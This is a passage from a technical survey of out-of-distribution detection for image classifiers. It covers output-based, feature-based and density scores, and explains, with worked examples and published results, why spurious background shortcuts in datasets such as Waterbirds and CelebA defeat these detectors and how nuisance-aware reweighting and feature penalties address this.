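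Much of the Mahalanobis method's early success came from additions to the basic score. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images, FPR95 was 67.5% for the MSP, 13.5% for ODIN and 45.5% for the basic Mahalanobis score. Changing the pixels as in ODIN, but to raise the Mahalanobis score, reduced the method's FPR95 to 7.7%. Also combining scores from several layers reduced it to 3.6%.

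A second feature-based score drops the Gaussian assumption. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) credits it to Sun and colleagues (2022). It is the negative distance from the input to its $k$-th nearest training example:

$$S_{k\text{NN}}(x) = -\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x_{(k)}) \rVert$$

The nearest-neighbour score is high if the training set contains at least $k$ images with similar features. It can handle classes that have irregular shapes in feature space. Suppose the images of one class form two tight clusters, at −5 and 5 on some feature, with mean 0. An input at 0 gets the best possible Mahalanobis score although no training image is near it, whereas its nearest-neighbour score is about −5. Some newer detectors keep several prototypes per class for a similar reason. A nearest-neighbour detector, however, has to store the feature vectors of the training images and search through them for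 every new input.

Under either distance, an input counts as familiar if its features as a whole lie close to those of the training images. Neither distance distinguishes features of the bird from features of the background.

### Density models

Another approach ignores the classifier, trains a generative model to estimate the probability density $p(x)$ of the images themselves, and flags images with low density. On some image tasks, this did worse than guessing. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained several kinds of generative model on CIFAR-10. The models assigned higher likelihood to house numbers than to photographs of the dogs, trucks and other objects they had trained on. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the generative model IGEBM had an AUROC of 43% on the same task.

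In a follow-up, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), the same group offered an explanation. In high dimensions, the points with the highest density can be very different from typical samples. Suppose one draws 3,072 numbers, as many as make up a CIFAR-10 image, independently from a standard normal distribution. The density is highest where every number is zero, yet almost every sample lies about 55 units from that point. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore proposed flagging inputs with unusually high likelihood as well as those with unusually low likelihood. This detected the unfamiliar images in several of the difficult cases, but not all.

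According to *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021), the failure is most common when the unfamiliar images are simpler than the training images, as house numbers are. Another remedy is to divide the likelihood by that of a second model, which cancels whatever makes simple images likely under both. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* illustrates how such a ratio separates familiar from unfamiliar data better than the likelihood alone.

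The Mahalanobis score also measures density, but it uses features that the network learned for telling classes apart and assumes that they form Gaussian clouds. Density in pixel space, by contrast, depends on every detail of the image, including many unrelated to its class.

### Training with outliers

The scores so far, apart from those of generative models, work on a classifier that someone has already trained. Another option is to train the classifier on examples of unfamiliar inputs. In outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2019, the training data include a set of unlabelled outliers, and the loss has an extra term:

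$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \alpha \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K} \sum_k \log p_k(x)\Big]$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy on labelled images. The second, weighted by $\alpha$, is smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability. For a two-class bird classifier with pictures of boats and cats as outliers, training would push both class probabilities for those pictures towards 50%, so that the MSP falls below the threshold.

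Liu and colleagues apply the same idea to the energy score. They add a penalty for familiar images that score below one margin, $a$, and for outliers that score above another, $b$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[\max(0, a - S_{\text{energy}}(x))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\max(0, S_{\text{energy}}(x) - b)^2\big]$$

This kind of training fixes the level of the logits, which ordinary cross-entropy does not constrain. The table gives the average FPR95 in their experiments over the same six unfamiliar datasets.

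| Method | Outliers in training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | No | 51.0% | 80.4% |
| ODIN | No | 35.7% | 74.6% |
| Energy score | No | 33.0% | 73.6% |
| Mahalanobis | No | 37.1% | 54.0% |
| Outlier exposure | Yes | 8.5% | 58.1% |
| Energy training | Yes | 3.3% | 47.6% |

Training with outliers greatly improved detection on CIFAR-10 and barely changed classification accuracy. On CIFAR-100 the gains were smaller, and outlier exposure did slightly worse than the Mahalanobis score, which didn't require retraining the classifier.

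The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a varied collection scraped from the web. Liu and colleagues removed the CIFAR images, but a collection that broad probably still contains many pictures similar to the scenes and textures in the tests. A hospital or factory may have no comparable source of outliers. If its outliers are nothing like the unfamiliar inputs it later receives, it has little reason to expect the same improvement.

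### Where the scores stand now

In these papers, the familiar images were mostly small, and the unfamiliar ones came from datasets that looked quite different. In a more recent study, Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors on eight ImageNet-1K classifiers, using 14 existing sets of unfamiliar images and a new one of their own.

Results on the existing sets depended heavily on the classifier. With the best detector for each set, FPR95 averaged 57.1% for ResNet-50 and 21.2% for EVA02-L, a larger network trained on more data. EVA02-L's FPR95 ranged from 1.2% on pictures of plants to 48.2% on the hardest set. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because nobody can pick the best detector for each set in advance.

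Flaws in the test sets can instead make detectors look worse than they are. Many sets contain objects that belong to one of the 1,000 classes, and a detector that correctly accepts them gets a worse FPR95. When Rozumnyi and colleagues used hand-cleaned samples of 11 of the sets, the average FPR95 for EVA02-L fell from 22.6% to 12.2%. *Decodable but Not Detectable* describes a different mistake, in which experimenters call a class unfamiliar even though it was in the data they used to fit the detector.

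The new set, Fi-ImageNet-1k, consists of 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that show none of its classes. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, but is labelled as an electric ray. These images are hard because the people who built ImageNet had already mistaken each one for a known class. They also come from the same collection as the familiar images, so a detector can't rely on a difference in photographic style. The table gives FPR95 for some of the scores, where guessing would give 95%.

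| Score | ResNet-50 | EVA02-L | DINOv3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.8% | 70.5% | 80.2% |
| Maximum logit | 87.0% | 67.8% | 71.6% |
| Energy score | 88.9% | 67.2% | 70.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 91.0% | 66.7% | 93.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 91.5% | 75.3% | 84.0% |
| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 80.2% | 65.0% | 64.4% |

The last row shows a refinement of the Mahalanobis score that scales all feature vectors to the same length and subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all classes together. It reached 64.4% with DINOv3-7B, another large pre-trained network, the best result for any of the eight classifiers. The basic Mahalanobis score was close to guessing with the same network. The energy score did better than the MSP with the two large networks but worse with ResNet-50.

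Detectors that use models trained on images paired with text can also score an image by comparing it with the names of the 1,000 known classes and a list of other names. The score is the share of the total similarity that falls on the known classes. When a language model generated the other names as near relatives of each known class, the best FPR95 was about 51%. It fell to 6.0% when Rozumnyi and colleagues instead supplied the true names of the unfamiliar objects. The model's representation was therefore good enough to separate the images, but only if the detector was given the right names.

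In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) examined why rankings vary so much by applying 21 detectors to 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different training methods. The type of unfamiliar data explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of detector and training method explained another 21%, far more than either did alone. Several detectors performed best or nearly best on the standard ResNet-50, probably because researchers had developed them on it. Krumpl and colleagues conclude that no detector is best for every model, and recommend scores based on distances or feature statistics for models with unusual training.

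The detectors were also tested on separating the classifier's correct answers from its mistakes on familiar images. The MSP did this fairly well, with an AUROC of 84.8%. Nearest neighbours reached 63.2%, and GRAM, a detector based on correlations between features in several layers, was at chance with 50.0%. The order was reversed for separating misclassified familiar images from unfamiliar ones, where the MSP scored 67.7%, nearest neighbours 84.0% and GRAM 89.7%. A detector that recognises familiar images even when the classifier gets them wrong will do well on an OOD benchmark, but it will also accept those wrong answers. The MSP may therefore be the better choice for a landbird over water that the classifier calls a waterbird, provided that the classifier is at least slightly less confident when it is wrong.

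## Why a shortcut misleads the detector too

The second premise requires the detector to flag the boat on water, for which every answer a bird classifier can give is wrong. This can be hard because most detectors compute their scores from the same network that learned the shortcut. The shortcut can make the boat resemble a bird in the network's outputs, its features or both.

### Outputs that follow the background

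Zhang and Ranganath explain the failure of output-based detectors with a simple approximation. Let $f(x)$ be the logits and $z$ the nuisance, here the background. If the network relies mainly on the background, then

$$f(x) \approx g(z)$$

for some function $g$. A waterbird over water and a boat on water have the same $z$, so they get roughly the same logits. If those logits are 4 and 0, both pictures have an MSP of 98% and an energy score of 4.02. Switching to another output-based score doesn't help much, because they all start from the same logits. A cat in a living room has a background that never occurred in training, so its logits may well be closer together, and the detector can still flag it.

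The approximation is better on some tasks than on others. In Zhang and Ranganath's version of the coloured digits, the digit agreed with the label in only 75% of the training examples, while colour agreed in up to 90%. At 90%, the network correctly classified 48.9% of test images in which colour and label were unrelated, about what it would get by looking only at colour. On Waterbirds with the same correlation strength, accuracy was 89.4%, so that network clearly used the bird as well as the background.

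Partial reliance can still defeat a detector. Suppose the log-odds of "waterbird" (the difference between the two logits) are the sum of a contribution from the object and a contribution from the background:

| Picture | Object | Background | Log-odds | Confidence in "waterbird" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird over water | 2 | 3 | 5 | 99.3% |
| Boat on water | 0 | 3 | 3 | 95.3% |
| Landbird over water | −2 | 3 | 1 | 73.1% |

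The boat scores higher than the landbird, a real bird from the training distribution, because the landbird's features are evidence against the predicted label and the boat's features favor neither bird. If one bird in ten belongs to a minority group, the threshold must be 73.1% or lower to accept 95% of the birds, and the detector then accepts every boat. FPR95 is therefore 100%, even though nine birds in ten score above the boat and the AUROC is 90%. If half the test birds belong to minority groups, the AUROC falls to 50%.

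*Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same reversal with a toy dataset. This reversal may also help explain why Zhang and Ranganath, whose test sets represented all groups equally, sometimes found AUROCs near or below 50% for output-based detectors.

A network's outputs can stay confident even when an image contains an unfamiliar nuisance feature. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, trained networks on photographs of skin lesions without rulers and on breast ultrasound images without written annotations. They then tested whether detectors could flag images that did contain a ruler or an annotation. The MSP had AUROCs of 49.3% to 55.8%, close to chance, while the Mahalanobis score had AUROCs of 72.5% to 77.1%.

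To see how the rulers and annotations affected the diagnosis, the researchers covered them in each of the 478 cases with patches from the same image and ran the network again. In some cases, adding the artefact produced a prediction about as confident as those on ordinary images. One possible reason they give is that a ruler can resemble an intensity pattern associated with a diagnosis in the training data. They add that networks of this type can be overconfident on inputs far from their training data for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. These images differ from the boat because they show known classes with a new artefact.

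### Features that keep the background

Feature-based detectors can use more information than the logits contain, including good features of the bird itself. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) compared networks trained on ordinary Waterbirds images with networks trained on the same birds against plain grey. The networks trained on ordinary images relied heavily on backgrounds, yet both kinds were about equally accurate on birds against grey. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) found the same on a wider range of problems. Ordinary training produced core features about as good as those from a method designed to protect minority groups, and most of that method's advantage came from how the last layer weighted the features.

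The features also encode the background. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) reports that some neurons just before the last layer respond to core features, some to spurious ones and some to both. Zhang and Ranganath measured how much nuisance information the features contain by training a separate model to predict the nuisance from them. For Waterbirds, the AUROC for telling water from land was 0.92 at a correlation strength of 0.7 and 0.93 at 0.9. For CelebA, the AUROC for telling men from women was 0.85 and 0.88 at the same strengths. Strengthening the correlation therefore changed the amount of nuisance information only slightly.

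Distance-based detectors add up differences over all the features. Suppose a detector uses a single core feature, on which boats and waterbirds have equal spread and averages three standard deviations apart. If its threshold accepts 95% of the birds, it also accepts about 15% of the boats.

The detector might also use 99 other independent features on which boats and birds have the same distribution because their backgrounds are alike. A bird's squared Mahalanobis distance would then average 100, and the threshold would rise to about 124 to allow for ordinary variation in all 100 features. The boats' difference on the core feature would add only 9, for an average of 109, so the detector would accept about 84% of them. Indoor cats that differed from birds by three standard deviations on all 100 features would average 1,000, and the detector would flag practically all of them.

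Zhang and Ranganath add the caveat that a perfect estimate of the birds' density would still let a detector catch the boats if the features contain all the information needed to tell the two apart. That is true if no bird ever has the core features of a boat, because the birds' density is then zero wherever those features occur. It fails if the two overlap even slightly, as in the example above, where the detector misses most boats even though its density estimate is exact. Real detectors also have to estimate the density, and an error on one core feature matters more when few other features separate the boats from the birds.

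The training objective does little to encourage features that would clearly separate out-of-distribution inputs from the training classes. In a two-class bird dataset, detecting beaks helps the network tell a duck from a sparrow, but recognising boats doesn't. Pre-training on a broad collection of photographs may supply features for recognising boats anyway.

*Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes a related problem in detectors that score parts of an object separately. Features computed from the whole image often carry background information into every part, and the resulting correlations between part scores can raise the false positive rate.

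A landbird over water is harder still for a feature-based detector, because its bird features and its background features are both familiar.

### A proof that boats can get any confidence

Ming and colleagues prove a version of the output-based failure in a simplified model, which they take from *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020). The label $y$ is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and waterbirds have probability $\eta$. The core and environmental features follow Gaussian distributions whose means depend on the label:

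$$\mathbf{z}_{\text{inv}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{inv}}, \sigma_{\text{inv}}^2 I), \qquad \mathbf{z}_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\boldsymbol{\mu}_e, \sigma_e^2 I)$$

An environment here is a source of data with its own correlation between backgrounds and labels, such as photographs from one country. The core mean $\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{inv}}$ and variance $\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2$ are the same in every environment, while $\boldsymbol{\mu}_e$ and $\sigma_e^2$ vary.

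The proof starts with the best linear classifier for a single environment. For one Gaussian feature with mean $\mu$ for waterbirds and $-\mu$ for landbirds, the evidence for "waterbird" is

$$\log \frac{p(z \mid y=1)}{p(z \mid y=-1)} = \frac{(z+\mu)^2 - (z-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{2\mu}{\sigma^2}\, z$$

The best weight on a feature is therefore $2\mu/\sigma^2$. This weight is the same in every environment for core features but usually changes between environments for a single environmental feature, so one might hope to expose a shortcut by checking whether weights stay constant.

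The next step shows that this can fail, because a suitable mixture of environmental features can have a constant weight. The mixture is a direction $\mathbf{p}$ of length one such that

$$\frac{\mathbf{p}^\top \boldsymbol{\mu}_e}{\sigma_e^2} = \beta$$

with the same positive $\beta$ in every environment. Suppose there are two environments and two environmental features, all with variance 1. In the first environment the waterbird means are (1, 0.5), and in the second they are (−1, 2). The first feature points towards "waterbird" in one environment and towards "landbird" in the other. But the mixture of 0.6 times the first feature plus 0.8 times the second has mean 1 for waterbirds in both environments, so $\beta = 1$.

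Finding such a direction means solving one linear equation per environment, with one unknown per environmental feature. A solution always exists if the environments' mean vectors are linearly independent, which requires at least as many environmental features as environments. We call the mixture $s = \mathbf{p}^\top \mathbf{z}_e$ the shortcut signal. A classifier that gives $s$ the weight $2\beta$ and the core features their usual weights is the best classifier for those inputs in every environment. A training method designed to find a classifier that is best in every environment can therefore produce one that uses the shortcut.

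Now give this classifier a boat. Ming and colleagues assume that the boat's core features are orthogonal to $\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{inv}}$, so they contribute nothing to the log-odds. Only the shortcut signal and the class frequencies remain:

$$P(y=1 \mid \text{boat}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(2\beta s + \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\right)}}$$

Setting this probability to a chosen confidence $c$ and solving for $s$ gives

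$$s = \frac{1}{2\beta} \log \frac{c\,(1-\eta)}{\eta\,(1-c)}$$

This has a solution for any $c$ strictly between 0 and 1, so for any chosen confidence in that range, some boat can reach it. With equally common classes and $\beta = 1$, the formula becomes $s = \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{c}{1-c}$. A confidence of 0.9 needs a signal of about 1.1, and 0.99 needs about 2.3. A boat with no shortcut signal gets a confidence of 0.5.

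### What the proof leaves open

The theorem shows that such boats exist, but not how common they are. Suppose boats have the same backgrounds as waterbirds and $\beta = 1$. If $\sigma_e = 1$, the signal has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and about 10% of boats reach the 2.3 needed for 99% confidence. If $\sigma_e = 2$, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 2, and about 80% of boats reach 2.3.

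The theorem also doesn't cover how confident the classifier is on birds, and a detector depends on how its confidence on boats compares with its confidence on birds. If the core features separate the two kinds of bird so well that 95% of birds get a confidence above 99.9%, the usual threshold would flag a boat at 99%. Boats with even stronger shortcut signals would still get through, but they might be very rare.

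Any linear classifier that puts some weight on an unbounded background signal can be made arbitrarily confident in this way. The argument's more informative point is that the shortcut can survive a search for a classifier that is best in every environment, though this depends on the number of environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that, in the linear case, one such search, invariant risk minimization, recovers the classifier based only on core features once there are more environments than environmental features. They expect complex data to have far more environmental features than environments, so this result is probably little help with photographs.

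A related result explains why a learner might prefer the shortcut. With equally common classes, a classifier that uses only the shortcut signal has a lower risk than one that uses only core features whenever

$$\sigma_e \beta > \frac{\lVert \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{inv}} \rVert}{\sigma_{\text{inv}}}$$

Each side is the distance from zero to a class mean, in standard deviations. If that distance is 2 for the shortcut and 1.5 for the core features, the shortcut classifier is right about 97.7% of the time and the core-feature classifier about 93.3%. In this case, the background is the better predictor as long as the environments stay the same.

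The model also assumes linear features, Gaussian distributions and unlimited data. Its conclusion is about confidence and doesn't cover detectors based on distances between features. The assumption that a boat contributes no evidence for either bird can be relaxed, since the result also holds if the boat's core features vary at random, provided they are equally likely under both labels. A boat whose hull resembles a swan would violate that condition.

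### What happened in the experiments

In experiments published in 2022, Ming and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a small image network, for 30 passes through the data and repeated each setting four times. For Waterbirds, they started from a pre-trained network and generated datasets with correlation strengths of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The table gives the average FPR95 for the energy score. The non-spurious column averages over two collections of scenes and the SVHN house numbers.

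| Correlation strength | Spurious OOD | Non-spurious OOD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.9% | 19.2% |
| 0.7 | 74.2% | 37.4% |
| 0.9 | 74.4% | 51.3% |

Detection of spurious inputs got worse as the correlation rose, though nearly all of the change came between 0.5 and 0.7. The results also varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 12 to 13 percentage points. The rise of 14.5 points, measured with four runs at each end, has a standard error of about 9 points, so the Waterbirds figures alone are only suggestive.

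In the first row, the correlation strength is 0.5, so the background carries no information about the label and the classifier has no shortcut to learn. Yet the detector accepted 59.9% of the spurious inputs, about three times the share of non-spurious inputs it accepted. Part of the difficulty must therefore come from something other than the shortcut. The test scenes come from the same collection of places as the training backgrounds, and this similarity alone may make them hard to detect.

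Detection of non-spurious inputs worsened even more as the correlation rose, although their backgrounds were supposed to be unfamiliar. One possible reason is that a strong shortcut lowers the scores of minority-group birds. The threshold would then have to fall to keep accepting 95% of the birds, letting more inputs of every kind through.

The coloured digits give clearer evidence than CelebA. FPR95 for unseen digits on familiar colours was 5.4% when each digit's two usual background colours appeared in 50% of its training images, which made colour and digit unrelated. It rose to 13.5% when they appeared in 70% and to 30.5% when they appeared in 90%. The first two figures varied by about two points between runs. On CelebA, raising the correlation strength from 0.7 to 0.8 changed FPR95 only from 70.2% to 71.3%, well within the variation between runs.

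The classifiers' predictions also point to a shortcut. Besides labelling 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds, the classifiers labelled 86.5% of the bald men in CelebA as grey-haired, the label that usually went with men in training. The CelebA figure is harder to interpret, because bald men may tend to be older and some may have a little grey hair left.

Average accuracy on birds was 96.9% at a correlation strength of 0.5 and 94.7% at 0.9, so an engineer looking only at accuracy would have had little warning.

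### Five scores compared

Ming and colleagues then compared three output-based scores (MSP, ODIN and energy) with two feature-based ones (Mahalanobis and GRAM). The table shows FPR95 first for spurious inputs, then for non-spurious inputs. Each class's usual nuisance feature appeared in 90% of the images for each digit, 70% for Waterbirds and about 80% for CelebA.

| Score | Coloured digits | Waterbirds | CelebA |
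|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 43.0% / 3.2% | 74.7% / 47.5% | 83.7% / 22.6% |
| ODIN | 38.1% / 1.9% | 77.3% / 34.1% | 81.1% / 11.5% |
| Energy | 30.5% / 7.7% | 74.2% / 37.4% | 71.3% / 13.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 15.0% / 0.04% | 69.4% / 0.8% | 78.8% / 2.3% |
| GRAM | 4.3% / 0.05% | 58.3% / 0.7% | 81.2% / 3.1% |

Every score did worse on spurious inputs on every dataset. The gap was most striking on Waterbirds, where the Mahalanobis score accepted 0.8% of non-spurious inputs and 69.4% of spurious ones. Someone who tested it only on house numbers and unrelated scenes would conclude it was nearly perfect. Compared with the MSP, the Mahalanobis score removed almost all the errors on non-spurious inputs but lowered the error rate on spurious inputs by only 5 percentage points.

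This is roughly what one would expect if the distance is large when the background changes and small when only the object does. Ming and colleagues' plots of the CelebA features are consistent with this, since house numbers lie well away from the faces, while bald men lie between the two hair-colour groups and partly overlap them. Men and women are well mixed within each group, however, so gender doesn't dominate the plot. This mixing is compatible with Zhang and Ranganath's finding that a model can often recover gender from the features, because a two-dimensional plot discards most of them.

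Feature-based detectors don't always fail on shared nuisances. GRAM accepted only 4.3% of the unfamiliar coloured digits, even when the correlation was strong. A plain colour is a much simpler nuisance than a lake, and the shapes of the digits may stand out more clearly in the early layers that GRAM uses. No score did well on spurious inputs for both Waterbirds and CelebA, and the best score differed between the two datasets.

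Ming and colleagues also tried five training methods meant to find features that work in every environment. With the energy score on Waterbirds, these gave FPR95s between 70.8% and 73.8%, compared with 74.2% for ordinary training. The small gains are consistent with the theorem but don't test it closely, because the experiments treated each background as an environment, whereas the theorem concerns environments that differ in how backgrounds relate to labels. Zhang and Ranganath later got a larger improvement by reweighting the training data to break the link between nuisance and label.

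### The repetition

Zhang and Ranganath repeated the basic experiments on the same three kinds of data, also with ResNet-18 for Waterbirds and CelebA, and averaged the results over five runs. Spurious inputs were again generally harder to detect than non-spurious ones. Four output-based scores (MSP, maximum logit, energy and ODIN) got worse at detecting spurious inputs as the correlation grew stronger. The Mahalanobis score's results were poor but changed less with the correlation, as one would expect if the features contain about the same amount of nuisance information at every correlation strength.

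The absolute numbers were often quite different from those in Ming and colleagues' comparison. On Waterbirds, the Mahalanobis score did worse than the three output-based scores even when the correlation was strong, whereas Ming and colleagues had found it slightly better than all three.

Zhang and Ranganath attribute part of the difference to the fact that they used only the features just before the last layer, while Ming and colleagues combined features from all layers. Earlier layers keep more low-level information about an image, which may help a detector. But combining layers requires a set of OOD images for tuning, so the 0.8% figure may be hard to match in practice.

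The CelebA labels also differed, with Zhang and Ranganath using blond or not blond instead of grey or not grey. Both teams tested on bald people, but a network could easily treat baldness as more similar to grey hair than to blond hair, so there is little reason to expect the same numbers.

The random seed used to generate the Waterbirds dataset determines which birds are paired with which backgrounds. When Zhang and Ranganath tried several seeds, the baseline AUROCs changed drastically, even though the correlation strengths were the same. Averaging over training runs doesn't remove this variation if every run uses the same generated images.

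The seed also complicates comparisons between correlation strengths, because each strength needs its own generated dataset. With only one dataset for 0.5 and one for 0.9, part of the difference in detection could come from the particular pairings. This is unlikely to explain the whole trend, since results agree across scores and datasets, but a difference of a few points on a single version of Waterbirds is weak evidence.

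Zohrabi and colleagues benchmarked eleven existing detectors and found that further training a pre-trained network on Waterbirds tended to make detection worse, especially for feature-based scores, while a stronger correlation did more damage to output-based scores.

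## Training the classifier to ignore the nuisance

Most of the detectors described so far score the outputs or features of a classifier trained in the ordinary way. Zhang and Ranganath keep these scores but change how the classifier is trained, an approach they call nuisance-aware OOD detection. For output-based detectors, they reweight the training examples so that the background no longer predicts the label. For feature-based detectors, they also add a penalty for features that reveal the background. Someone has to identify the nuisance before training, but the finished detector needs only the image as input.

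Both steps come from nuisance-randomized distillation, which Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* to keep classifiers accurate when a spurious correlation no longer holds. They did not study detection.

### Reweighting the examples

In the first step, each training image with label $y$ and nuisance $z$ gets the weight

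$$w(y, z) = \frac{p(y)}{p(y \mid z)}$$

Suppose 1,000 training pictures show equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, with a correlation strength of 0.9. Each label has probability 0.5 overall, but over water a waterbird has probability 0.9 and a landbird 0.1. A waterbird over water therefore gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56, and a landbird over water gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. The 900 pictures with the usual pairing then have a total weight of 500, and so do the 100 with the unusual pairing. A rule that uses only the background is right on half the total weight, which is no better than guessing.

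The formula works because the training distribution is the product $p(x \mid y, z)\,p(y \mid z)\,p(z)$. Multiplying it by the weight replaces $p(y \mid z)$ with $p(y)$:

$$p_\perp(x, y, z) = p(x \mid y, z)\,p(y)\,p(z)$$

Under this reweighted distribution, $p_\perp$, the label and the nuisance are independent. Landbirds over water look the same as before but count for more.

In the earlier log-odds example, the water background made the classifier more confident about the boat than about a landbird over water. If reweighting removed the background's contribution and left the object's unchanged, every bird would get a confidence of 88.1% and the boat would get 50%.

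Puli and colleagues prove a guarantee for classification across the family of distributions that differ from the training distribution only in how nuisance and label are related. If the background can be determined from the picture, as it usually can in photographs, the ideal classifier under $p_\perp$ does at least as well on every member of the family as predicting from the class frequencies alone. If the family is varied enough, no other member's ideal classifier performs better in the worst case.

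The guarantee can fail if the input doesn't fully reveal the nuisance. In one of their examples, a feature equals the label minus the nuisance, plus noise. If the nuisance averages $a$ times the label, the feature averages $1 - a$ times the label. A classifier trained on data with $a = 0$ would treat a high value of the feature as evidence for a high label, but when $a = 2$ a high value is evidence for a low label.

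The theorem also doesn't cover boats. Zhang and Ranganath argue only that a classifier is more likely to give boats and birds different outputs if it can't rely on the background alone, so the case for better detection depends on their experiments.

Reweighting needs some pictures that break the correlation. At a correlation strength of 1.0 there are none, and just below that, a handful of them carry half the total weight. The usual formula for effective sample size divides the squared sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. By this measure, 1,000 weighted pictures are equivalent to about 840 equally weighted ones at a correlation strength of 0.7, 360 at 0.9 and 40 at 0.99.

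A large network can also memorise the few heavily weighted pictures. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* reports that, on several datasets, reweighting methods performed worse as training continued. Zhang and Ranganath save the network after every pass through the data and keep the version with the lowest reweighted loss on validation images.

### Using the image border

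If someone has recorded the background of every picture, the weights are easy to compute because $p(y)$ and $p(y \mid z)$ come from counting. Otherwise, part of the image can stand in for the nuisance. In their Waterbirds experiment, Puli and colleagues used the border outside the central 196-pixel square of each 224-pixel-wide image. They trained a second network to predict the label from this border and used its probabilities in place of $p(y \mid z)$.

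Those probabilities have to be well calibrated. If the true probability of a landbird given a certain border is 0.1 but the second network estimates 0.02, the picture gets a weight of 25 instead of 5. A network that had memorised its training pictures would instead give every correct label a probability near 1, so all the weights would be about 0.5 and the correlation would remain. Puli and colleagues avoid this by estimating each picture's weight with a network that did not train on that picture.

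The border is useful because it contains much of the background and usually little of the bird. If it contained a wing, the second network could recognise the bird from it, and the weights would then also reduce the influence of the bird's features.

### Removing the background from the features

Reweighting makes the background less useful for classification, but Zhang and Ranganath found that the features still contained almost as much information about the background as before. Distance-based detectors therefore still have the problem described earlier.

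Removing the background can help, as in this invented example with one feature for the object and one for the background. Waterbirds have a mean of (2, 2), landbirds have a mean of (−2, −2), and both features vary independently with variance 1 in each class. A boat on water lies at (0, 2), halfway between the two class means on the object feature and at the waterbird mean on the background feature. Its squared distance from the waterbird mean is 4. The detector's cutoff is the squared distance from the class mean that contains 95% of birds in that class, which is 5.99 with two features, so it accepts the boat. Without the background feature, the boat's squared distance is still 4, but the cutoff falls to about 3.84, so the detector flags the boat.

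The margin is narrow, because a boat at (0.5, 2), slightly more like a waterbird, has a squared distance of 2.25 and is accepted either way. The benefit is larger when the features contain a lot of background information, as in the earlier example, where 99 uninformative features raised the share of accepted boats from about 15% to about 84%.

To remove the background, Zhang and Ranganath add a second term to the reweighted loss:

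$$\mathbb{E}_\perp\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda \, I_\perp\big(z;\, \phi(x), y\big)$$

Here $I_\perp$ is the mutual information between the nuisance and the pair of the features $\phi(x)$ and the label. It measures how much information the pair contains about the nuisance, and it is zero only if the pair and the nuisance are independent. The constant $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

A third network, the critic, estimates the mutual information. When the nuisance has only a few possible values, the critic learns to predict it from the features and the label, and the penalty is

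$$I_\perp\big(z;\, \phi(x), y\big) = \mathbb{E}_\perp\left[\log \frac{p_\perp(z \mid \phi(x), y)}{p_\perp(z)}\right]$$

With two equally common backgrounds, a critic that can only guess gives each a probability of 0.5, and the penalty is $\log(0.5/0.5) = 0$. If it gives the true background a probability of 0.9 every time, the penalty is $\log(0.9/0.5)$, or about 0.59. The maximum is $\log 2$, about 0.69. A poorly trained critic underestimates how much information the features contain about the background, which makes the penalty too small.

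This doesn't work for a nuisance with many values, such as an image border. In that case, the critic learns to distinguish real combinations of features, label and border from ones where the border comes from a random image. Its outputs give an estimate of the same mutual information.

### Why the penalty includes the label

Making the features independent of the nuisance is not enough, because the features and the label together can still determine it. Zhang and Ranganath give an example in which the label and the nuisance are independent numbers, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The network adds them and subtracts 1 if the total exceeds 1. The resulting feature is independent of the nuisance, but anyone who knows both the feature and the label can calculate the nuisance exactly. If the label is 0.5 and the feature is 0.2, for example, the nuisance must be 0.7.

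Now suppose unfamiliar inputs have labels between −1 and 0 and the same range of nuisance values. An unfamiliar input with label −0.3 and nuisance 0.7 gets a feature of 0.4, in the middle of the familiar range. Half of the unfamiliar inputs fall within that range, whereas a feature equal to the label would separate them perfectly from the familiar ones. Including the label in the penalty rules out the bad feature. On Waterbirds at a correlation strength of 0.9, the penalty without the label also gave worse results than the penalty with it.

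The independence also has to hold under the reweighted distribution. In the original training data, at a correlation strength of 0.9, the bird in a picture is enough to guess the background correctly 90% of the time. A feature that identified the bird perfectly, using only the bird, would therefore have a mutual information of about 0.37 with the background. Penalising this would push the network to discard information about the bird. As the correlation approaches 1, features independent of the background could contain almost nothing about the label. Under the reweighted distribution, the mutual information between bird and background is zero, so features of the bird incur no penalty.

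*Red PANDA* (2022) takes a related approach to anomaly detection without classes. Every normal training image has a label for the nuisance to ignore. The network learns to represent the other attributes in a way that the nuisance doesn't affect, and the system then uses that representation to score anomalies.

### Results for classification

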